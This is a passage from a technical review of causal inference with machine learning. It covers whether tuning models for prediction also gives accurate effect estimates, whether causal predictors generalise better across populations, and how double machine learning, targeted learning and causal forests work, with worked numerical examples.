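Some of the best settings for estimating the effect were very different from the best settings for prediction. With 50 observations, the best elastic net penalty was about 18 times smaller for the effect than for prediction. At every sample size, including 2,000, the best learning rate for boosted trees was higher for the effect, and the best neural networks had two or three hidden layers for the effect but one for prediction. For the elastic net and the random forest, the differences had no consistent direction across sample sizes. Pichler and Hartig nonetheless conclude that the two kinds of tuning gave similar results. Different settings could give similar results if the error changes little over a wide range of settings near the best one, and some of the differences in the table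 may be noise in the search. Neural networks and the elastic net had the lowest errors and improved the most with more data. The flexible models also reliably identified the variable with no effect in samples too small for ordinary regression.

Pichler and Hartig find this reassuring because analysts with real data can only tune for prediction. I find it somewhat less reassuring, for two reasons.

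Their search scored the settings on the largest effect in the model, and those settings may not suit a small effect, which shrinkage harms less. They also measured the prediction error over 20 simulated data sets, whereas an analyst has only one, so the analyst's choice of settings will be noisier. *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks* (Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues, 2024) found that many common modelling choices may bias the estimated effect when the outcome is recorded as high-dimensional data, even in a randomised trial, where confounding is not a problem.

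The comparison between tuning and choosing variables rests more on reasoning than on a single experiment. The tuning simulations gave every model the right variables, so they do not measure what the wrong ones would have cost. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2022), an earlier review by the same two researchers, gives an idea of that cost. In its simulated data a confounder $C$ raises $X$ by 1 and lowers $Y$ by 1.5, and $X$ raises $Y$ by 0.5. The true causal model had the highest prediction error of the models in the comparison, but its effect estimates were correct. If $C$ and the noise in $X$ both have variance 1, a regression that omits $C$ puts the effect of $X$ at

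$$0.5 - 1.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.25,$$

which has the wrong sign. More data will not help, whereas the harm from a well-tuned penalty fades as the sample grows.

The ranking is less clear when confounding is weaker. The ridge penalty in the earlier example reduced the estimated effect of $x_1$ by 0.275. Omitting a confounder that has an effect of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9 with the cause would bias the estimate by about the same amount, 0.27.

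### When the correlations change

Pichler and Hartig also argue that causal inputs can improve prediction itself when a model is applied to a population where the variables are related differently. They simulate the smoking example from the start of this report. Using data from an observational study, they train one model on smoking, diet and lung volume, and another, the causal model, on smoking and diet alone. The model with lung volume is slightly better at predicting lung cancer in a second observational study. The causal model predicts better in a simulated clinical trial, where patients receive treatment for their lung volume and financial support, which breaks the links from smoking and cancer to lung volume and from income to smoking and diet.

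We can calculate the size of such a reversal in the toy regression with the disease score. Let smoking have variance 1. In the original population, the error variance is 0.5 for the model with lung volume and 1 for the model with smoking alone. Suppose doctors then restore everyone's lung volume to the same normal value. The lung-volume model now predicts the same score for everybody, so its error variance rises to 2, while the smoking model's stays at 1.

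In both examples somebody intervenes on the variable that the non-causal model relies on. Real populations may not change like that. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this question on 16 prediction tasks with real data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they sorted the variables using what researchers know about the causes of the outcome. In the diabetes task, for example, they counted education and former smoking as causes, and high blood pressure as a consequence. They trained many kinds of model in one population and tested them in another.

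In all 16 tasks, models that used every available variable were more accurate than models that used only the causes, both in the original population and in the new one. They also lost no more accuracy between the two populations. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in the new population. In theory, causal predictors have the smallest *worst-case* error when interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily large and the data include all the direct causes. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute this, but they doubt that these assumptions hold in data of this kind.

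Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked again at three of the data sets with the largest gaps. Many of the variables that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causes changed their relationship with the outcome most between populations, while many non-causal variables barely changed theirs. A true causal mechanism should stay the same, so either the labels were wrong or the data lacked some confounders. Machlanski and colleagues then simulated

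$$y = ax + s\,b\,r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the cause, $r$ stands for the non-causal variables, and $s$ is 1 in the training data. With $s$ still 1 in the test data, the model with all the variables predicted better. With $s$ at −1, the causal model did.

When $r$ is a single variable with variance 1 and is independent of $x$, the model with both variables has an error of $(1-s)^2b^2$ beyond the noise, and the causal model has an error of $s^2b^2$. The causal model therefore has the lower error only when $s$ is below one half, meaning that the non-causal relationship loses more than half its strength or reverses. This helps explain why ordinary changes of state or year seldom favour the causal model.

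Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the predictive value of non-causal variables to hidden confounders. In their example, $Y$ rises with $X$ within each population, but a regression on the pooled data finds that $Y$ falls as $X$ rises, because a hidden variable has a different average in each population. Adding a variable that carries information about the hidden one improves predictions in new populations, even if that variable causes nothing. This is awkward for anyone who wants to estimate effects from the same data, because the confounding also biases those estimates.

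Other results are mixed. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), a network using only direct causes predicted well for new groups of patients, but a version fine-tuned on all the variables did better. *CAFE* (2026) reports more favourable results for a system that uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it constructs new input variables. Under simulated changes that left the causal mechanisms intact, the system's performance fell three to four times less than that of the strongest correlation-based methods. It also kept 91.4–95.2% of its performance when the data moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. But CAFE uses the graph as a soft guide and does not restrict the model to causes, so its success is consistent with that of Nastl and Hardt's larger models.

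All of these tests measure predictive accuracy. A model with every variable may forecast best in Texas and still give the wrong effect for each of its inputs. The evidence against using causal inputs as a general method for prediction therefore doesn't count against Pichler and Hartig's claim about effects.

### Choosing among models with the same variables

An analyst who has chosen the variables still has to choose between models, and can only compare their predictions. Scholz and Bürkner tested whether the model that predicts better then also estimates effects better. They used Bayesian regressions, which return a distribution of plausible values for each coefficient. Their simulated graph has a treatment $x$, an outcome $y$ and four other variables. Of these, $z_1$ influences both $x$ and $y$, $z_2$ influences only $y$, $z_3$ influences only $x$, and $z_4$ is a collider. They fitted models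 with five different sets of variables.

| Variables besides the treatment | Departure from the ideal set | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1, z_2$ | none | unbiased, most precise |
| $z_1$ | omits a cause of the outcome | unbiased, less precise |
| $z_1, z_2, z_3$ | adds a cause of the treatment | unbiased, less precise |
| $z_2$ | omits the confounder | biased |
| $z_1, z_2, z_4$ | adds the collider | biased |

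The models with the same variables differed in their likelihood, which is the assumed shape of the random variation in the outcome, and in their link function, which converts the value of the linear formula into a typical outcome. Some outcomes had a lower bound, as incomes do, and others had bounds on both sides, as proportions do. Scholz and Bürkner combined the likelihoods, shapes, links and two true effects (zero and positive) into 144 configurations. They simulated 200 data sets of 100 observations from each configuration, then fitted 60 models to each of the 28,800 data sets, running 1,728,000 regressions in total.

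They scored predictions by the probability a model gave to outcomes not used to fit it, and effect estimates by their root mean squared error. They compared effect estimates only among models with the correct link, because a different link changes the scale of the coefficient. The table gives the share of data sets in which better predictive scores went with lower effect error. Each range covers the three outcome shapes they simulated.

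| Outcome and link function | Right variables | Wrong variables |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bounded, log | 95–96% | 59–69% |
| Lower-bounded, softplus | 96–99% | 71–79% |
| Double-bounded, logit | 63–76% | 51–66% |
| Double-bounded, cauchit | 88–91% | 89–92% |
| Double-bounded, cloglog | 78–94% | 73–93% |

For lower-bounded outcomes, prediction is an excellent guide to the accuracy of effect estimates if the model has the right variables, but a poor one otherwise. The evidence from double-bounded outcomes is much weaker. With the cauchit link, having the right variables made no difference to how often better prediction went with more accurate effect estimates. With the logit link, the relationship was loose even with the right variables, which Scholz and Bürkner attribute to effect errors that were already too small to fall much further.

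False positives are more informative than the size of the error, because a better predictor among biased models can have a smaller error and still be badly wrong. When the true effect was zero and the models used the right variables, the 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in around 5% of cases, or the rate fell towards 5% as predictions improved. When the models omitted a confounder or included a collider, the rate rose with better predictions or stayed near 100%, so choosing the best predictor among them can make a false discovery more likely.

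Predictive accuracy probably tracks the accuracy of the effect estimate so well in the good cases because the same fault harms both. If the outcome has a heavy tail and the model assumes a thin one, a few extreme values pull the coefficient away from the truth, and the model also gives new outcomes the wrong probabilities. Regularisation, however, can improve predictions by deliberately biasing the coefficients. Scholz and Bürkner used flat priors, which impose no penalty, and their models had only four to six parameters. They note that the relationship might change with regularisation in sparse data. They also removed about 7% of the fitted models for failing to converge or predicting far worse than the best one. Their result supports choosing a likelihood by its predictions, but it gives little evidence about choosing a penalty, a tree depth or a stopping time that way.

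### Linear data and known graphs

All the true effects in Pichler and Hartig's main simulations are linear, so ordinary regression has the right formula and no bias, and a flexible model can at best match it when there are enough observations. In the data-poor simulation, the elastic net performed best partly because it also assumes linear effects. Pichler and Hartig acknowledge this and expect neural networks to do better on real data, where nobody knows the right formula.

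There is a good argument for that expectation. Let a confounder $L$ follow a standard normal distribution, and let both the treatment and the outcome equal $L^2$ plus independent noise of variance 1, so that the treatment has no effect. An analyst who adjusts for $L$ in a linear regression achieves nothing, because $L$ and $L^2$ are uncorrelated. The variance of $L^2$ is 2, so the regression reports an effect of

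$$\frac{2}{2+1} = 0.67,$$

and a larger sample only makes it more precise. A flexible model with the same two inputs could learn the curve and report an effect near zero. An analyst who thought of adding $L^2$ to the regression would get there too, but with dozens of confounders that takes a lot of luck. Pichler and Hartig do not run an experiment of this kind. Their closest test is the one with the product of two inputs, in which the regression had the right products and beat the network. The gain from flexibility is therefore plausible, but their simulations do not demonstrate it.

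Both studies also assume that the causal graph is known. Pichler and Hartig think that researchers can often work out the direction of the arrows from existing knowledge, but that estimating it from data is extremely hard. Even with a correct graph, one model usually won't give every effect. In the example where $C$ influences $X$ and both influence $Y$, a model of $Y$ on $X$ and $C$ gives the correct effect of $X$, which is 0.5. Its slope for $C$ is −1.5, but the total effect of $C$ is $-1.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = -1$, because $C$ also acts through $X$. To estimate that total effect, the analyst needs a separate model without $X$.

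Software makes it easy to forget that the variables must be chosen causally. To demonstrate their package, Amesöder, Hartig and Pichler trained a network to predict where African elephants live from 19 climate variables, using a penalty and early stopping, and reported an average conditional effect with a bootstrapped interval for each variable. The model is reasonable as they present it, as a way to correlate the environment with where the species occurs. But they chose the variables without a causal graph, and one of them, isothermality, is by definition the ratio of two others, so it cannot change while the rest stay fixed.

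## The case for using prediction only as a step towards the effect

Pichler and Hartig estimate the effect from a model of the outcome. That model has to get one particular slope right, but training only improves its predictions. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, remove that requirement. They use flexible models to predict the treatment and the outcome from the confounders, then calculate the effect from the differences between the actual and predicted values. Their formula still works when the predictions are moderately wrong. Targeted learning and causal forests also use flexible models in estimators designed for the effect.

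### Why a plugged-in prediction biases the effect

Suppose that a treatment $D$, such as cigarettes per day, has an effect of $\theta$ per unit on an outcome $Y$, and let $X$ stand for the confounders:

$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + U, \qquad D = m(X) + V.$$

Here $g(X)$ is the confounders' contribution to the outcome, $m(X)$ is the treatment expected given the confounders, and $U$ and $V$ are noise that the confounders do not predict. Econometricians call this the partially linear model because the treatment enters linearly, while the confounders can enter in any form. The functions $g$ and $m$ are nuisance functions, which the analyst must estimate to get $\theta$ but has no interest in.

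An analyst who knew $g$ could subtract $g(X)$ from the outcome and regress the rest on $D$. The plug-in estimator does the same with a prediction $\hat g$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{plug-in}} = \frac{\sum_i D_i\,(Y_i - \hat g(X_i))}{\sum_i D_i^2}.$$

Substituting the model for $Y$ gives its error:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{plug-in}} - \theta = \frac{\sum_i D_i U_i}{\sum_i D_i^2} + \frac{\sum_i D_i\,(g(X_i) - \hat g(X_i))}{\sum_i D_i^2}.$$

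The part with $U$ averages out to zero and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the usual rate for a standard error. The part with $g - \hat g$ is about $\mathbb{E}[m(X)(g(X) - \hat g(X))]/\mathbb{E}[D^2]$, which differs from zero when the errors in $\hat g$ are correlated with the confounders' influence on the treatment. With many confounders, a regularised model's error typically shrinks like $n^{-\varphi}$ with $\varphi$ below one half. The bias therefore shrinks more slowly than the standard error, and the confidence interval becomes less reliable as the sample grows.

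For example, take one confounder $L$ with variance 1, and let $D = L + V$ and $Y = 0.5D + L + U$, where both noise terms have variance 1. Suppose regularisation shrinks the estimated $g$ by a tenth, from $L$ to $0.9L$. Predictions are barely worse, since the error variance rises only from 1 to 1.01, but the plug-in estimate of the effect tends to 0.55 instead of 0.5. With 10,000 observations, its standard error is about 0.007, so the bias is about seven standard errors and a 95% interval almost never contains the true effect.

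Chernozhukov and colleagues found a large bias of this kind when they simulated the plug-in estimator with a random forest, even though $g$ was a very smooth function of a few variables and looked easy for a forest to learn. The average conditional effect is also a plug-in estimate, because it puts a fitted model into the formula for a slope.

### Double machine learning, step by step

Chernozhukov and colleagues also predict the treatment, which is why they call the method double machine learning. The method works as follows for the partially linear model.

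1. Split the data at random into, say, five folds.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other four, train one model to predict $D$ from $X$, and another to predict $Y$ from $X$ alone, without $D$. Call the predictions $\hat m(X)$ and $\hat\ell(X)$.
3. In the fold set aside, compute the residuals $\tilde D = D - \hat m(X)$ and $\tilde Y = Y - \hat\ell(X)$.
4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn.
5. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals:

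$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \tilde D_i \tilde Y_i}{\sum_i \tilde D_i^2}.$$

The treatment residual is the part of a person's smoking that diet, income and the other variables in $X$ do not predict. If $X$ contains all the confounders, that part is as good as random, so its relation to the part of the outcome that $X$ does not predict reflects the effect of smoking.

The idea is older than machine learning. If both predictions come from ordinary linear regression on the full sample, the residual regression gives the same coefficient on $D$ as one multiple regression of $Y$ on $D$ and $X$. This is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. In 1988, the economist Peter Robinson extended the approach to flexible functions of the confounders.

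The regression assumes the same effect for everybody. If the effect varies, the estimate converges to a weighted average that gives more weight to people whose treatment the confounders predict poorly. Suppose the effect is 0 in one half of the population, where the treatment residuals have variance 1, and 1 in the other half, where they have variance 3. The estimate then converges to 0.75, although the average effect is 0.5.

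### What is left of the errors

Write $\delta_m = \hat m - m$ and $\delta_\ell = \hat\ell - \ell$ for the errors of the two models, where $\ell(X) = \mathbb{E}(Y \mid X) = \theta m(X) + g(X)$. Together they imply an error in $g$ of $\delta_g = \delta_\ell - \theta\delta_m$. The treatment residual is then $V - \delta_m$, and what remains of the outcome residual after subtracting $\theta\tilde D$ is $U - \delta_g$. The error of the estimate is therefore

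$$\hat\theta - \theta = \frac{\sum_i (V_i - \delta_m)(U_i - \delta_g)}{\sum_i (V_i - \delta_m)^2},$$

and the numerator expands into

$$VU - V\delta_g - U\delta_m + \delta_m\delta_g.$$

The term $VU$ is noise that would be there even if the analyst knew both nuisance functions, and it produces the standard error. In $V\delta_g$ and $U\delta_m$, one model's error multiplies noise. These terms average to zero because the confounders do not predict the noise, as long as the models were trained on other observations. Only the product $\delta_m\delta_g$ remains. Cao (2026), in *When Prediction Error Is Not Enough*, derives an equivalent expression for the bias:

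$$\mathbb{E}(\hat\theta) - \theta \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta_m\delta_g]}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \mathbb{E}[\delta_m^2]}.$$

The sign of $\delta_m\delta_g$ matters because the two models' errors cancel out if they are unrelated across values of $X$, but add up if both models shrink the influence of the same confounder.

The numerical example is of this unfavourable kind. If regularisation shrinks both predictions by a tenth, so that $\hat m = 0.9L$ and $\hat\ell = 1.35L$ instead of $L$ and $1.5L$, the estimate tends to $0.515/1.01 = 0.510$. A single nuisance error of 0.1 put the plug-in estimate 0.05 away from the truth, but the bias of double machine learning is about 0.01, the size of the product of two such errors. This bias is still about one standard error, and it lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to about 83%. If both predictions shrank by a twentieth, the bias would be 0.0025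 and the coverage about 94%.

The bias must become small relative to the standard error, which falls like $n^{-1/2}$. If both nuisance errors are the same size, each must therefore fall faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The table gives the bias in the example, in standard errors, when both models shrink their predictions by a share that falls with the sample size at each of several rates.

| Nuisance error | Plug-in, $n$ = 10,000 | Plug-in, $n$ = 1,000,000 | Double ML, $n$ = 10,000 | Double ML, $n$ = 1,000,000 |
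|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n^{-1/5}$ | 11 | 45 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| $n^{-1/4}$ | 7.1 | 22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $n^{-1/3}$ | 3.3 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The errors do not have to be equal. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the example of lasso regressions in which only a few variables matter. With $s$ relevant variables and $n$ observations, the error is about $\sqrt{s/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If 10 variables matter for the outcome and 100 for the treatment, the errors with 10,000 observations are about 0.03 and 0.1. Their product is 0.003, a third of a standard error.

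This trade has a limit in the residual-on-residual version because $\delta_g$ contains $\theta\delta_m$. The bias therefore includes the squared error of the treatment model, and even a perfect outcome model cannot make up for a poor treatment model. Chernozhukov and colleagues also analyse a version that estimates $g$ directly and needs only the product of the errors in $m$ and $g$ to be small. In a randomised trial the analyst knows $m$, so $\delta_m$ is zero and a poor outcome model reduces precision without causing bias. When the conditions hold, the analyst can compute the standard error as if both nuisance functions were known.

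### Orthogonality

The formula tolerates small prediction errors because of a property called Neyman orthogonality. If both models in the example shrink their predictions by a share $s$, the plug-in bias is $s/2$ and the bias of double machine learning is $s^2/(1+s^2)$. When $s$ is small, the bias of double machine learning is much smaller because it grows roughly with the square of $s$.

In general, an estimator sets the average of some expression, called the score, to zero. Let $\psi(W; \theta, \eta)$ be the score, where $W$ is the data on one person and $\eta$ stands for the nuisance functions, with true values $\theta_0$ and $\eta_0$. The score is orthogonal if

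$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(W;\theta_0,\,\eta_0 + r(\eta - \eta_0))\big]\Big|_{r=0} = 0$$

for every candidate $\eta$ near the true one. This means that a small mistake in the nuisance functions, in any direction, has no first-order influence on the equation that determines the effect.

The plug-in estimator uses the score $(Y - g(X) - \theta D)D$. Moving $g$ by $\Delta g$ changes its average by $-\mathbb{E}[D\,\Delta g(X)]$, which is generally not zero when the confounders influence the treatment. Double machine learning uses

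$$\psi = [\,Y - \ell(X) - \theta(D - m(X))\,]\,(D - m(X)).$$

Changing $\ell$ or $m$ affects its average only through products of a function of $X$ and a residual that $X$ does not predict, and those products average to zero.

For a yes-or-no treatment, the orthogonal score starts from the plug-in estimate of Doutreligne and Varoquaux's direct method, which is the average difference between everybody's predicted outcomes with and without treatment. It then corrects this estimate by adding the average outcome residual, with each residual weighted by $1/\hat p(X)$ for the treated and $-1/(1-\hat p(X))$ for the untreated, where $\hat p(X)$ is the estimated probability of treatment. Statisticians call this augmented inverse probability weighting.

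Suppose that for some kind of patient the model underestimates the outcome under treatment by 1, and that 55% of these patients get the treatment. With the correct weight, $1/0.55$, the correction adds back exactly 1. If the analyst instead estimates the probability of treatment as 50%, the correction adds $0.55/0.50 = 1.1$, which is 0.1 too much. The remaining error is again the product of the outcome error, 1, and the weighting error, 10%.

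The same construction also corrects estimates of the average conditional effect. According to *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025), the correction for an average slope weights the outcome residuals by minus the slope of the log density of the treatment given the confounders. For a normally distributed treatment with constant variance, that weight is the treatment residual divided by its variance.

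The ridge regression in the previous section estimated effects of 0.725 and 0.225 for two correlated inputs whose true effects were 1 and 0. Suppose $x_1$ is the treatment and $x_2$ is the confounder. The best prediction of $x_1$ is $0.9x_2$, and a correction based on it adds 0.275 to the estimated effect of $x_1$, bringing it to exactly 1. If the treatment model also shrinks, to $0.8x_2$, the corrected estimate is 0.9975. The error in the estimated effect almost disappears, even though both models are wrong.

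### Cross-fitting

The terms $V\delta_g$ and $U\delta_m$ no longer average out if a model was trained on the observation it predicts. A flexible model then fits part of that observation's noise, so its error is correlated with the noise it multiplies.

In the running example, suppose the outcome model has absorbed a tenth of the unpredictable part of each $Y_i$ and the treatment model has absorbed none. Every outcome residual is then a tenth too small, so the estimate tends to 0.45 instead of 0.5, a bias of about five standard errors. Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed a similar case in which the model's error shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, but the bias still grows relative to the standard error.

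Training on other folds removes this problem, and rotating the folds means that every observation still contributes to the final estimate. Ahrens and colleagues isolated the benefit in a simulation with instruments, which are variables that shift the treatment and affect the outcome only through it. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 observations and 200 instruments, six of which mattered, and the true effect was zero. All the estimators used an orthogonal score. When boosted trees predicted the treatment without cross-fitting, the average estimate was 0.37, and none of the 1,000 confidence intervals contained zero. With five-fold cross-fitting, the average estimate was −0.02, and 96% of the intervals contained zero.

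For a few kinds of model, analysts can show that overfitting is harmless and skip splitting the data. Cross-fitting works for any learner, but the estimate then depends on how the data are split into folds. In one analysis, Ahrens and colleagues estimated how hospital admission affects patients' out-of-pocket medical spending, with 404 households in the comparison. Their estimates from five random splits ranged from 3,204 to 3,486 dollars, a difference of about 30% of a standard error. They recommend repeating cross-fitting with different random splits and reporting the median estimate.

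Orthogonality and cross-fitting each help to estimate effects accurately. Ahrens and colleagues simulated data modelled on 9,915 American households to estimate how eligibility for a 401(k) pension plan affects savings. The true average effect in the simulation was about 6,889 dollars. They gave every estimator the same random forest settings.

| Estimator | Cross-fitting | Bias in dollars | Coverage of the 95% interval |
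|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, outcome model only | no | 644 | 81.5% |
| Plug-in, outcome model only | yes | 595 | 83.4% |
| Weighting by treatment probability only | no | 747 | 85.3% |
| Weighting by treatment probability only | yes | 756 | 85.1% |
| Orthogonal score | no | 142 | 91.1% |
| Orthogonal score (double machine learning) | yes | 47 | 94.5% |

The comparison favors the non-orthogonal estimators because their intervals use the true spread of the estimates, which would be unknown in practice. However, random forests also generated the simulated outcomes and treatment probabilities, so the data contained relationships that forests could learn well.

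### What the method requires of its models

Pichler and Hartig consider double machine learning the method closest to their own, but find theirs easier to implement and understand. They also write that the validity of double machine learning "depends only on the unbiasedness of the models involved". This is wrong, because unbiased models are neither necessary nor sufficient for the method to be valid.

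The method is meant to make regularised models usable, so the nuisance models can be biased. In the example with a shrinkage of a twentieth, both were biased, and the interval still had almost the right coverage.

Unbiased models are also not enough. The outcome model that absorbed a tenth of each observation's noise is unbiased, since its predictions equal $\ell(X)$ on average, but it still moved the estimate to 0.45. Even with cross-fitting, unbiased models are not enough. Suppose the treatment model is right on average over many training samples, but its predictions scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently of the outcome model's errors. The scatter adds 0.09 to the variance of the treatment residuals, and the estimate tends to $0.5/1.09 = 0.46$.

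The method needs an orthogonal score, sample splitting or a substitute for it, and a product of nuisance errors that shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Whether neural networks and trees reach that rate is a separate question. Pichler and Hartig are right that the method has no advantage over multiple regression when all the models are ordinary linear regressions.

### Targeted learning

Mark van der Laan and Daniel Rubin introduced targeted maximum likelihood estimation in 2006. It keeps the plug-in formula but adjusts the predictions first. *Improving Efficiency and Power in Small Rare-Disease Trials* (2026) describes the procedure in four steps: an initial fit, a targeting step, substitution into the effect formula, and a confidence interval. Van der Laan's school calls the wider programme targeted learning.

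The initial fit often comes from the Super Learner, a weighted combination of several models that minimises cross-validated prediction error. That criterion concerns the outcome, which, in the words of *A generalization of moderated statistics to data adaptive semiparametric estimation* (2017), "is not the target of our analysis". The initial estimate can therefore contain leftover confounding. The targeting step fits one extra coefficient $\varepsilon$:

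$$\hat\ell^{\,1}(D,X) = \hat\ell^{\,0}(D,X) + \hat\varepsilon\,h(D,X), \qquad h(D,X) = \frac{D}{\hat p(X)} - \frac{1-D}{1-\hat p(X)}.$$

Choosing $\hat\varepsilon$ by least squares makes the residuals, weighted by $h$, add up to zero. That weighted sum is the correction from the orthogonal score, so the updated predictions need no further correction. *Score-Preserving Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) states more generally that the updates exactly eliminate the plug-in bias.

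Suppose half the patients get a treatment, and the initial model underestimates the treated patients' outcome by 1 but predicts the untreated patients' outcome correctly. Then $h$ is 2 for the treated and −2 for the untreated, and least squares gives $\hat\varepsilon = 0.25$. The update raises the treated predictions by 0.5 and lowers the untreated ones by 0.5. Both predictions are now 0.5 too low, so the difference between them, the estimated effect, is correct.

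*Targeting Learning* (2020) gives a practical reason to prefer this form. The final estimate is still a plug-in, so it stays within the quantity's possible range. An estimated probability, for example, stays between 0 and 1, whereas a separately added correction can push it outside. In large samples the choice matters little. Lechner and Mareckova (2025), in *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning*, note that cross-validated targeted learning and double machine learning are asymptotically equivalent for the average effect.

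### Causal forests

Double machine learning and targeted learning are easiest to use for estimating a single number, such as the average effect. In *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, Wager and Athey (2015) estimate the effect for people with particular characteristics $x$. An ordinary regression tree splits people into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome in each. A causal tree instead estimates the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and the untreated in each leaf, and a causal forest averages many such trees. If age strongly predicts the outcome but the treatment works differently for men and women, a tree built for prediction will tend to split on age, while a causal tree built to find differences in effects will tend to split on sex.

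Wager and Athey require "honest" trees, in which one subsample determines the splits and another estimates the effects in the leaves. Otherwise the splits would pick out groups whose effects look unusual, and the same data would then be used to estimate those effects. They proved that with honest trees, subsamples of a suitable size, overlap, and average outcomes that do not jump as $x$ changes, the estimate at a given $x$ is approximately normal around the true effect. This gives valid confidence intervals in large samples. They regard theory as more important here than in prediction, because held-out data do not contain the true effects, so the forest cannot be tested against them.

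A leaf is never perfectly narrow, so some confounding can remain inside it. If the treated people in a leaf covering ages 50 to 60 are on average 57 and the untreated 53, and the outcome rises by 0.5 per year of age, a useless treatment will appear to have an effect of 2. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager dealt with this in *Generalized Random Forests* (2016) by first predicting the treatment and the outcome from the confounders and subtracting those predictions, as in double machine learning. The forest then determines which people resemble $x$, and the effect is estimated by regressing the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals, with the most weight on those people. In the simulations in *Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2018), this centering could improve causal forests substantially when there was confounding.

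Lechner and Mareckova compared double machine learning with centred forests in a large simulation study. Double machine learning was best for the average effect and for effects in a few large groups, unless the confounders strongly determined who got the treatment. Forests were better for fine-grained effects. Lechner himself designed the forest that held up best under such strong selection.

### Assumptions that remain

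None of these estimators relaxes the causal assumptions. Ahrens and colleagues write that double machine learning "is not a panacea", since researchers must still decide which effect is interesting and whether the data can identify it. If the analyst leaves out a confounder, the treatment residual still contains its influence. Adjusting for a collider such as lost lung volume biases the estimate just as it does in ordinary regression.

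Poor overlap is also easier to see here. If the confounders nearly determine the treatment, the treatment residuals are tiny and the standard error is large. With a yes-or-no treatment, a treated person who had a 1% chance of treatment gets a weight of 100 in the correction.

Researchers also still have to choose a flexible model, and the estimate can depend on that choice. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed 258,352 tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to estimate how much faster workers take up better-paid tasks. They ran double machine learning with 12 different models for the nuisance functions, and the estimates ranged from −3.9 to 2.1. Both extremes came from neural networks that explained about 1% of the variance of the held-out outcome. Their standard errors were above 3, so these estimates are almost uninformative about the effect. Three versions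 of boosted trees explained about 85% of the variance of the outcome and 74% of the variance of the treatment, and gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06.

Prediction error was a useful warning there, and Ahrens and colleagues recommend reporting it for every candidate model. But selecting models by prediction error means tuning for prediction again, now for two nuisance functions, while the bias in the effect estimate depends on how the two models' errors combine.

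## Whether the settings that predict best also estimate effects best

Choosing nuisance models by prediction error relies on better predictions leading to better effect estimates. This can fail in three ways. Prediction error may rank the candidate models in the wrong order. It may rank them roughly correctly but still pick a model whose estimate is much worse than the best one available. Or the estimate may be close to the truth while its confidence interval misses the truth too often. Pichler and Hartig found that tuning for prediction did little harm to effect estimates, but the true effects in their simulations were linear. Results in other simulations range from almost no loss to intervals that miss the truth nearly half the time.

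### Ranking by prediction error

Bach, Schacht and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Tuning for Causal Inference with Double Machine Learning*, tested the assumption on 1,600 simulated data sets from a 2019 competition. The data came from 16 processes with 200 confounders, a yes-or-no treatment and either 1,000 or 2,000 observations. Some processes were linear and others were not, and in some the effect varied between people. The researchers tuned lasso regressions, random forests, boosted trees and an automated search over many kinds of model, all for prediction, and used each in double machine learning. They scored each pair of nuisance models by a combined loss,

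$$\text{RMSE}(\hat m)\,\big[\text{RMSE}(\hat m) + \text{RMSE}(\hat\ell)\big],$$

where RMSE is the root mean squared error on held-out data. The bias of double machine learning is roughly an average of $\delta_m(\delta_\ell - \theta\delta_m)$, so the combined loss has the same form, with the effect $\theta$ set to 1.

Learners with a low combined loss were less likely to have a large bias. Picking the learner with the lowest combined loss also gave the smallest average error over all 16 processes, compared with picking by outcome error alone, always using the automated search, or blending all the learners. But the learner with the lowest loss did not always have the lowest bias. In one process with little noise, for example, lower loss clearly went with lower bias across all the learners, but hardly at all among the best-fitting ones.

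One reason is that the loss compares predictions with noisy observed treatments and outcomes, not with the true nuisance functions. Suppose two treatment models miss the true function by 0.10 and 0.08 on average, and the noise in the treatment has variance 1. Their expected squared prediction errors are 1.0100 and 1.0064, a difference of 0.0036. With 1,000 held-out observations, chance shifts that difference by about 0.008 if the models' errors are unrelated, so the worse model will often score better. Choosing the worse model does little harm when the errors are this small, because if the outcome model is equally accurate, the bias is at most about 0.01, a third of a standard error.

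Prediction error was a poorer guide to whether to assume one effect for everybody or let the effect vary. In the processes with a constant effect, the constant-effect version of double machine learning estimated the effect better in nearly 60% of runs, but predicted the outcome better in only 33%. Where the effect varied, choosing by prediction error gave the better version in 76% of runs. An analyst who chooses this way will therefore tend to let the effect vary, and will lose some precision when it is constant.

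Bach and colleagues also compared ways of dividing the data for tuning. Tuning on the full sample worked about as well as tuning separately inside each cross-fitting fold, and tuning by fold takes several times the computation. Setting aside half the data for tuning worked worse. With the lasso, in one linear data-generating process, this raised the error from 1.1 to 1.5 times that of an estimator that knows the true nuisance functions. The disadvantage faded in larger samples.

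### When both models make the same mistake

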